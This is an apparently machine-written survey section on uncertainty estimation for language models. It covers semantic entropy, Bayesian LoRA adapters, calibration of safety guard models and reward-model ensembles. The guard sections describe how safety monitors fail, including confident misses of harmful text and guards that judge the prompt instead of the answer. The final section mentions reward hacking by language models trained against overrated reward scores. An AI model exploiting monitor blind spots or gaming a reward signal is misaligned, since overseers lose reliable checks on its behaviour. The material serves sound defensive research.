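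$$u_{\mathrm{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by T keeps a long answer from looking uncertain merely because it has more tokens, but the average can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. For example, if the model gave a date in a 21-token sentence a probability of 10% and every other token 99%, the mean is 0.12 nats. A three-token answer with 85% for each token has a mean of 0.16, so the monitor would rate the sentence with the doubtful date as less uncertain.

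Variation in wording inflates both entropy and mean negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris, but writes "Paris" half the time and "It is Paris" the other half. The entropy is 0.69 nats over both complete strings and the first token, but 0 over meanings. If each word is one token and only the first is uncertain, the mean NLL is 0.69 for "Paris" and 0.23 for "It is Paris", a threefold difference between answers that are equally likely to be right.

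Disagreement between networks has the same weakness. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned five versions of a model on trivia questions. One version wrote its answers in lower case and the others capitalised them, so the five almost never agreed on the first token, even when their answers meant the same thing.

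### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature* on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false. The monitor computes it as follows:

1. Sample K answers to the same question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
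2. For pairs of answers, ask a smaller language model whether each implies the other.
3. Put answers that imply each other into the same cluster.
4. Compute the entropy of the clusters, where n_c is the number of answers in cluster c:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{K} \ln \frac{n_c}{K}$$

If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0, even if their wording differs. A variant weights each cluster of answers with the same meaning by the probabilities of those answers instead of by their number.

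Semantic entropy samples all K answers from one set of weights, so it involves no Bayesian averaging. It requires K extra generations, and a small sample can miss an alternative meaning. If a model gives an alternative meaning a probability of 5%, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it.

Two kinds of probe avoid the sampling. Both are simple classifiers that read the model's internal features just before it starts to answer. A semantic entropy probe predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. A correctness probe predicts whether the answer will be right, so training it requires questions with known answers.

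### Confidently wrong answers

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions rewritten to have open-ended answers (MedicalQA). Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each set, and a language model judged the answers. For each model and question set, the paper used about 700 questions to train the probes, 150 to choose thresholds and 150 for testing. It computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers per question.

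The table gives results on TriviaQA. All columns except accuracy show the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean NLL | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 66.4% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 63.2% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 50.4% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
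| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 78.3% | 82.3% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

Averaged over the models, semantic entropy beat mean NLL by 18 AUROC points on TriviaQA, 10 on BioASQ and 8 on MedicalQA. Some of this gain probably comes from ignoring differences in wording, but semantic entropy also used ten extra samples. It beat the correctness probe on some models but not others. With only 150 test questions, the AUROCs have standard errors of about 2 to 5 points, so the probe's lead on Qwen could be due to chance.

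On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero or close to it, and some of them were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call these wrong answers confidently wrong, because the model gives the same false answer every time. No entropy threshold can separate them from correct answers with the same score. If 60 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those are wrong, the monitor must accept all 60 or none, so a stricter threshold cannot bring the error rate below 20%. The correctness probe gave these low-entropy answers a range of scores, and it often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores.

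This limit matters when a team sets a strict error target. For each target from 5% to 30%, Phillips and colleagues chose the most permissive threshold that met it on the 150 threshold-setting questions, then measured the error rate on the test questions. For Ministral on BioASQ, no entropy-based score let the model answer more than a trivial share of questions with an error rate below 15%. The actual error rate missed the target by 18.7 percentage points on average with mean NLL, 10.0 with the semantic entropy probe and 7.1 with semantic entropy itself. Adding the correctness probe reduced these gaps to 7.0, 6.9 and 6.1 points.

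Some of the misses would have happened with any score, because 150 questions are too few for such targets. If a threshold accepts 40 answers and two are wrong, it appears to meet a 5% target, but the true error rate could be as high as 15%. A safer procedure would require the upper confidence limit on the error rate to meet the target, as with the small tests in the previous section.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with a correctness probe generally helps. Their detailed results support this well for mean NLL, where adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but less well for semantic entropy, where it did so in only 5. A team with enough compute to draw the samples should therefore test the combination before adopting it. Otherwise, the correctness probe alone is a strong option, since it takes a single pass.

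The tests covered only short answers from fairly small models, and Phillips and colleagues warn that larger models may fail in other ways. The probe also needs labelled questions. They trained the combined score on the same questions as the probe, so the combined score's results are slightly optimistic.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which can leave a model giving its answers probabilities close to 1, whether they are right or wrong. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3 models on 500 examples. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the correct option directly. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning first and received a reward of 1 if its final option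 was correct and 0 otherwise. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the token for its final option.

The table shows accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE), on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Before this training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9% | 68.6%, 7.4% | 73.7%, 24.4% |
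| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 21.0% | 79.1%, 8.8% | 81.8%, 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 16.8% | 81.3%, 6.0% | 83.8%, 14.8% |

Reinforcement learning gave the most accurate models, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly as large as their error rate. The 8B model was wrong 16.2% of the time and had an ECE of 14.8%. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the small fall in ECE came mostly from fewer mistakes rather than better-calibrated probabilities.

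Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on its answer before it writes the final token. Once it has written "so the answer must be B", the next "B" is almost certain, even if the reasoning was shaky. The training reward doesn't depend on confidence, and when they sampled 64 responses per question from the original models, they found no well-calibrated reasoning for the training to reinforce. Their fix adjusts the final token's probability during training, which cuts ECE by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

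The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning made a well-calibrated model overconfident. The experiment also compares models that reason with models that answer directly, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning. Manchingal and colleagues cite 2023 work by Katherine Tian and others on models trained with human feedback, a different kind of reinforcement learning. In those models, confidence stated in words was often a better signal than the models' probabilities.

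The entropy of the final token is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty for a model that reasons before it answers. A monitor could sample several complete responses and compare their conclusions, as semantic entropy does, but it would need enough compute to generate several chains of reasoning.

### A posterior over a small adapter

A full Bayesian treatment of a language model is infeasible for most teams. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model need about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Five separately trained copies would need about 80 gigabytes and five times the training, and a full Laplace approximation would need a matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

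Researchers avoid most of this cost by treating only an adapter as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The constant α sets the size of the update. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank r is 8, W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used an adapter with 4.5 million trainable weights for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is less than 0.06% of the model's parameter count.

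Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the Laplace approximation to an adapter's weights after standard training. A version that needs less computation covers only the last layer.

An adapter ensemble trains several adapters on the same frozen model and averages their predictions. Five of Zhang's adapters would hold only 22 million weights, but each prediction would still take five passes through the full model. Adapters that share a starting model can also become too similar for their predictions to differ. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters together with reinforcement learning, giving each the same responses and rewards. The adapters became nearly identical within two or three passes of training, and their mutual information fell almost to zero. A penalty that pushed them apart prevented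 this. Riaz's team used the disagreement between adapters to guide a search for new solutions to mathematical problems, but a safety monitor would lose its signal in the same way. Manchingal and colleagues trained their adapters separately, with different ranks, learning rates and samples of the data.

Variational methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. BLoB, from 2024, gives each weight in A a mean and a variance. The method of Zhang and colleagues instead treats the adapter as a sum of r simple parts and learns a probability of switching each one on:

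$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\pi_j)$$

Here b_j is a column of B and a_j is a row of A. This resembles MC dropout, except that training sets the probabilities. It adds only 520 parameters to the model.

All these methods represent uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, so they may miss a factual error that every adapter inherits from the original model.

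### Bayesian-LoRA

*Bayesian-LoRA*, by Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), makes the posterior even smaller. For each of the two factors A and B, it learns a distribution over a small matrix U, which is 9 × 9 in the main tests.

1. Draw numbers from a Gaussian and pass them through a learned invertible function to get U. This lets the distribution of U take shapes other than a Gaussian.
2. Expand U to the size of the factor by multiplying it by a learned matrix on each side, then add a little random noise.
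3. Multiply the sampled B and A, add the result to the frozen weights, and run the model.
4. Repeat with N samples and average the predictions.

Training maximises the evidence lower bound, as in other variational methods. If the distribution of U shrinks to a point and the noise disappears, the update has the form of an ordinary LoRA update.

Bayesian-LoRA added 0.42 million weights to the 4.48 million in an ordinary adapter. It took 1.23 times as long to train as the ordinary adapter and used 1.003 times the peak memory. Prediction took 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four, the number used in the main accuracy and calibration tests. Laplace-LoRA took only 1.12 times as long to train but 4.4 times as long to predict, or 1.9 times in its last-layer version.

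Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and tested its calibration. The last row covers a model fine-tuned on science questions (OpenBookQA) and tested on computer science, engineering, law and health. All figures are expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test questions | Ordinary adapter | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
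|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 30.8% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 24.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Mean of the six | 18.0% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean of four new subjects | 35.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 15.2% |

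The 84% reduction in ECE that the paper highlights comes from the first row. Across the six sets, Laplace-LoRA did slightly better on average and had the lower error on four of them. Temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement, without extra passes. On the new subjects, even the best method's confidence was typically off by 15 percentage points.

Bayesian-LoRA had a clearer advantage on harder mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, ECE was 12.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, 10.7% with temperature scaling, 7.1% with Laplace-LoRA and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA also raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.1%. With a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, ECE fell from 9.0% to 6.3%.

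These figures don't show whether Bayesian-LoRA is better at ranking wrong answers below right ones by confidence. WinoGrande and BoolQ questions have two options, so temperature scaling reduces calibration error on them without changing the ranking. A Bayesian method that reduces calibration error by a similar amount may not improve the ranking either.

### What the Bayesian step adds

Zhang and colleagues ran most of these methods on one newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same six question sets. The table shows their results averaged over the six sets. The last column gives the mean NLL of the correct option, where lower is better.

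| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 85.1% | 12.1% | 0.73 |
| MC dropout | 85.2% | 11.2% | 0.67 |
| Adapter ensemble | 85.8% | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.78 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7% | 0.43 |
| Zhang's method | 85.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

The ensemble was the most accurate but improved calibration only a little. The variational methods improved ECE and NLL without a large change in accuracy, but with ten samples they took about six to ten times as long to predict. Laplace-LoRA is harder to judge because its NLL on ARC-Easy was 1.04, more than twice that of the ordinary adapter, but Lin and colleagues measured 0.41 on the same questions with an older model. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the same gain in ECE.

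Manchingal and colleagues come closest to testing an alarm. They compared token entropy, semantic entropy, Laplace-LoRA and an ensemble of five adapters on Gemma-2-9B. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, then the accuracy on the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage. TriviaQA appears twice, with a supporting passage and without one.

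| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, no adapter | 78.6%, 79.5% | 85.0%, 71.0% | 72.9%, 73.5% |
| Semantic entropy, no adapter | 70.9%, 77.5% | 81.1%, 72.5% | 72.3%, 75.0% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 81.2%, 83.5% | 84.5%, 90.0% | 79.2%, 75.5% |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 80.6%, 84.5% | 84.7%, 92.0% | 77.7%, 83.5% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 72.3%, 82.5% | 78.7%, 88.0% | 70.6%, 78.0% |
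| Ensemble, lowest probability | 84.4%, 85.0% | 85.0%, 91.5% | 83.3%, 84.5% |

(They label this version of Laplace-LoRA "Bayesian-LoRA", but it is not the method of Lin's team.)

On TriviaQA with a passage, the ensemble's accuracy on accepted answers was 21 points higher than the adapter-free model's, but the two models' uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones equally well. Almost all the gain came from better answers, and fine-tuning may account for most of it. A single ordinary adapter with token entropy would isolate the effect of the Bayesian step, but the comparison doesn't include one. Laplace-LoRA, which builds on a single adapter, reached 90.0%, close to the ensemble's 92.0%. Without a passage, the ensemble led Laplace-LoRA by 8 points.

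In the tests by Manchingal and colleagues, semantic entropy ranked errors no better than token entropy, whereas in the tests by Phillips and colleagues it did much better than mean NLL. The two comparisons used different token scores. Manchingal and colleagues used the entropy of the first answer token, which often determines a short answer. Their semantic entropy was also exactly zero for most questions, so it could not rank those questions against each other. For short answers, first-token entropy is worth trying before sampling multiple answers to compute semantic entropy.

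The ensemble's advantage was clearest when the model received the wrong evidence or a mismatched question. On OpenBookQA, the AUROC for detecting such inputs was 53.8% with token entropy, 64.2% with Laplace-LoRA and 76.6% with the ensemble's predictive entropy. On ARC-Challenge, the figures were 47.2%, 51.2% and 74.2%. Both Bayesian methods include fine-tuning, which could partly explain their lead over token entropy, so the gap between the two is better evidence that averaging different adapters helps. On CoQA, the two Bayesian methods performed about equally well.

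The last row of the table uses the ensemble's probabilities without averaging them. Manchingal and colleagues find the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives each answer, and let the model give a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest of every other. If five adapters put answer A between 60% and 80% and answer B between 10% and 30%, the model answers A. If the ranges are 45% to 80% and 15% to 50%, it offers both. Under this rule, the model gave a single answer to 47.6% of CoQA questions when given the right passage and 3.6% when given the wrong one. The rule needs no threshold, but the choice of adapters, like a threshold, affects how often the model gives a single answer, because adding an adapter can widen the ranges but not narrow them.

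Low uncertainty doesn't mean that a request is safe. Llama-3.1-8B had a mean token entropy of 0.03 nats on 250 harmful prompts, compared with 0.91 on 250 harmless ones. Entropy was low on the harmful prompts because the model had learned to refuse them and gave its refusals high probability. These scores can help find wrong answers, but guard models, which the next section covers, are the right tool for detecting harmful requests.

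### Long answers, agents and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few words or a single letter. In a long answer, some claims may be right and others wrong, and a single score doesn't show which. Semantic entropy also becomes uninformative, because ten sampled essays would probably all differ in some detail. Each would then form its own cluster, giving the maximum of 2.30 nats for almost any question. A monitor would have to split the text into claims and score each one, which multiplies the computation. The adapter comparisons above don't test this.

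Agents carry out tasks over many steps, which adds a further problem because later steps can build on an early mistake. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 40%, even though the risk at each step is low. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared token entropy, mean NLL and semantic entropy on agents' answers to questions that require several pieces of information, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A detector trained on the models' internal features ranked errors better than all three measures, like the trained detector for robots in the previous section. *LProp* did not include Bayesian adapters, so its results leave open whether disagreement between adapters would help an agent notice a mistake from an earlier step.

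The largest model in these comparisons has 30 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues measured only its accuracy and probabilities, not its ranking of errors. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but repeat the remaining ones more consistently, which would make them harder to detect with entropy. Teams that use such a model through a provider's interface often can't attach their own adapters, so they may have to rely on repeated samples or, if the provider supplies them, token probabilities. Either way, they need a test set of the model's own recent errors, because which score worked best varied even among four models of similar size.

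## Uncertainty in models that judge other models

Developers also use language models to judge text written by other language models. A guard model labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block unsafe text. Its errors let harmful text through or block harmless text. A reward model scores answers, and training pushes a language model towards answers with high scores, so scoring errors can teach the language model to keep producing bad answers.

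### Reading a probability from a guard

Most guards are language models fine-tuned to write a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A monitor takes the logits of these two tokens, z_safe and z_unsafe, and applies softmax to them alone, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Logits of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe" give a 12% probability of "unsafe". A system can block every text above a chosen probability and send texts near 50% to a reviewer. A harmful text that gets 45% may not be blocked, but it will still be reviewed. One that gets 1% is neither blocked nor reviewed, so confident misses are the most dangerous errors a guard model can make.

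A guard model can be well calibrated on average and still confidently miss harmful messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a guard labels every message safe with 99% confidence. It is right 99% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet it misses all 100 harmful messages.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in real models. It asked general-purpose language models to flag unsafe items from seven benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The table shows three of the five models in the main ranking.

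| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

OLMo had the lowest overall ECE of the five models but missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama looks almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items, but only because it flags nearly everything. Teams should therefore compute ECE separately for harmful and benign text and read it alongside the false-positive and false-negative rates.

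Sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers would cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% with Gemma. With OLMo, it would still be 24.7%. Hu rescaled the probabilities with one temperature per model, fitted on half of the items, which reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This rescaling can't improve these error rates, because with two labels it leaves every decision and the order of the items by confidence unchanged.

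The better model also depends on the cost of a miss. If 1% of messages are harmful and a miss is 10 times as costly as a false alarm, 1,000 messages would cost the equivalent of 151 false alarms with OLMo and 277 with Gemma. If a miss is 100 times as costly, the totals are 638 and 344. (This assumes that the error rates on the benchmarks carry over to real traffic.)

Hu also tested four dedicated guards. They were better calibrated than the general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. If a text breaks the policy of the company using a guard but not the guard's own policy, the guard can correctly give it a low probability of violation. No uncertainty score computed from the guard's output is designed to reveal that mismatch.

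### Early measurements and simple corrections

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). Several models gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another, so its average was a poor predictor of its error in any particular use.

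Temperature scaling helped much less here than in Hu's tests, lowering WildGuard's average on prompts only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others, because not every dataset had its own validation set. Hu fitted and tested it on different halves of the same pool. The models also differed, but the contrast suggests that fitting a temperature requires labelled examples from the traffic it will be used on.

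Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The monitor gives the guard a blank input, records the probability of each label, and divides later probabilities by these values before rescaling them to sum to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. Dividing by 90.5% and 9.5% has the same effect on its decisions as lowering the blocking threshold from 50% to 9.5%. The method lowered average ECE by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards tested on prompts, but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. It often raised ECE on answers, for example from 23.2% to 30.2% for Llama Guard 2.

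One reason may be that some guards judge an answer partly by the prompt before it. When Liu and colleagues replaced answers with a blank, which contains nothing harmful, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones.

Further training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be robust to paraphrasing, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on one benchmark by 35 to 40%. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

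### Accurate guards with poor probabilities

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) covers newer guards, testing twelve existing ones and its own, LLaDA-Guard. In the table below, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) are averages over six datasets of safe and unsafe text. F1 measures decisions at a 50% threshold, while AUPRC measures how well the guard ranks texts over all thresholds. ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL) also include a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

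| Guard | F1 | AUPRC | ECE | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3% | 90.6% | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 84.1% | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Of these six models, Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the highest ECE. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 26.9%, its AUPRC was 86.2% and its F1 was only 68.5%. With an ECE that high, a team would be misled if it read "90% unsafe" as a 90% chance that the text is unsafe. Qwen3Guard ranked texts much better than it classified them at a 50% threshold, so a team with labelled data could gain a lot by choosing another threshold.

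NLL penalises confident errors heavily, so it can reveal a severe problem that ECE misses. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian had similar ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's NLL was almost five times as high. By this measure, Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than answering 50% to everything, which would give an NLL of 0.69.

Lek and colleagues also measured an overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard labelled wrongly with more than 90% confidence. They plotted the rate without listing the values. LLaDA-Guard was low on both this rate and ECE, while Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both. The rate doesn't show what fraction of a guard's errors were confident. A guard that is wrong on 10% of examples and confident in half of those errors has the same 5% rate as a guard that is wrong on 5% and confident in every error. The rate also combines misses with false alarms,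 which a safety team would want to separate.

LLaDA-Guard gets its probability in a different way. It hides some words of the text x and measures how well a model can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods becomes a probability:

$$s(x) = \ln p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

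A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. The calculation applies Bayes' rule to the two labels with equal prior probabilities. It doesn't average over possible weights, so LLaDA-Guard is not a Bayesian neural network.

Reading the label token directly from the same LLaDA-Guard weights gave a lower F1 than the filling-in method on every dataset where Lek and colleagues tried both. They did not report the calibration of the direct version, so something other than the filling-in method may have improved the probabilities. They also left out temperature scaling, which might bring the other guards' calibration closer to LLaDA-Guard's. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was only 0.8 points better than Llama Guard 3's, and LLaDA-Guard's developers ran the comparison.

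Lek and colleagues also tested whether guards judge the answer or the prompt by attaching the same 250 safe answers to safe prompts and to unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It changed by 0.4 points for NemoGuard, which uses separate instructions for prompts and answers. A guard that judges the prompt instead of the answer can be confident and wrong, and dividing its logits by a temperature doesn't correct that.

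### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a label. The label's probability is then a poor measure of uncertainty, as it is for other models that reason first. To test why, Yaldiz and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on moderation data and replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to the opposite label. The label flipped in at least 92% of cases and its probability stayed close to 1, as expected if the label only repeats the conclusion of the reasoning.

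On OpenAI's moderation dataset, supervised training gave their 8-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 88.1% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.9%. With reasoning and reinforcement learning, accuracy was slightly higher, at 88.8%, but ECE was almost three times as high, at 10.7%. Their modified training reduced ECE to 7.1%, with an accuracy of 88.5%.

Saturated probabilities also make it hard to choose a threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1% of benign inputs, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that wrote only the label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A team could use the label-only guard to raise alarms and the reasoning guard to explain flagged cases to reviewers.

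### Estimating risk before the answer is complete

A guard that waits for a complete answer acts late, but the first few words may be compatible with both a harmful answer and a harmless one. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, therefore estimate the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe. They train the estimator as follows:

1. Let the protected language model write the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer.
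2. Sample 16 continuations from that point, and have a trained judge label each completed answer.
3. Use the share labelled unsafe as the training target. If 4 of 16 are unsafe, the target is 25%.
4. For each token written so far, record the 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities. Convert each of the 50 into ProbGuard's own word representations and average them, weighted by probability.
5. Train ProbGuard, a second language model, to predict the target from the prompt and these averages.

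ProbGuard does not need sampled continuations when it runs. It also does not use the protected model's internal features, so it can work with different models as long as their token probabilities are available.

The table shows its results after ten tokens, on prompts from three datasets. Each cell gives the Brier score (here the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the target), followed by the ECE. Lower is better for both.

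| Protected model | PKU | WildGuard | SEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014, 2.5% | 0.022, 2.6% | 0.056, 5.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.023, 2.8% | 0.033, 4.7% | 0.069, 9.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.004, 0.7% | 0.012, 1.3% | 0.027, 3.5% |

The paper's method averaged a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 3.7%. The best of 13 other methods, a version of Qwen3Guard for unfinished answers, averaged 0.142 and 13.1%. According to the abstract, the paper's method is the best calibrated in all nine settings, but ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE with Llama3 on SEval (9.4% against 9.9%). ShieldHead's Brier score in that setting was much worse.

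This comparison favours ProbGuard, because only ProbGuard was trained to predict these targets. The others were built for related tasks, such as deciding whether the text so far is unsafe. An answer can be safe so far and still have a high risk of ending badly, so a guard that correctly classifies the text so far can still score poorly in this comparison.

The targets also contain errors. On one dataset, the judge wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe answers unsafe. If this rate applied to the sampled continuations, a beginning that never led to harm would get an average target of about 6%. Using only 16 continuations also adds noise. On the PKU prompts with Qwen3-8B, estimates from 16 continuations differed from those based on 128 by a root mean square of 0.071, which is a mean squared difference of 0.005. Sampling noise may therefore explain about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score there.

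Most of ProbGuard's advantage seems to come from training on the share of unsafe continuations rather than from using the full softmax distribution. Huang and colleagues trained another version that used only the tokens written, without the alternatives. With Qwen3-8B on PKU, this version's Brier score was slightly worse (0.016 against 0.014), but its ECE was better (1.8% against 2.5%). The full distribution helped more consistently with Llama3, where ECE was 2.8% with it and 4.1% without.

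ProbGuard's uncertainty is about which answer the language model will write. It doesn't include uncertainty about ProbGuard's own weights or the judge's labels. All of its training prompts were harmful, so a team should check its calibration on ordinary traffic, where the risk is usually far lower.

### Bayesian methods on guard models

No one seems to have published a direct test of Bayesian averaging on guard models. The comparisons above all use single guards, without deep ensembles, MC dropout or a Laplace approximation. The closest result is Hu's test of agreement between five answers sampled from the same general-purpose model. Agreement ranked errors less well than the softmax probability did, but all five answers came from one set of weights, so the test did not measure the effect of averaging over different weights.

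Such a test would be feasible, since many guard models are small enough for Laplace-LoRA or an ensemble of adapters. It should compare these methods with a temperature-scaled softmax score from a single guard model, and count confident misses at a fixed false alarm rate. Lower ECE alone would not justify the extra forward passes.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

People train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives two answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A single answer's score has no softmax distribution, so there is no entropy to use as a warning. Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can serve as the warning instead.

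Uncertainty warnings are needed because choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the reward model's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is then overrated by about 1.8 on average. Training searches far more than 16 answers and can shift the language model towards overrated ones, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

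A common remedy scores each answer y by the ensemble's mean reward minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\, s^2(y)$$

Here s² is the variance of the members' scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five reward models give one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and −0.5. The second has the higher mean (2.5 against 2.0) but a variance of 2.5. With λ = 0.5, its penalised score is 1.25, so the first answer ranks higher. Using the lowest score instead of the mean is a harsher version of the same idea. Either way, the members' scores must share a zero point, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers but creates apparent disagreement.

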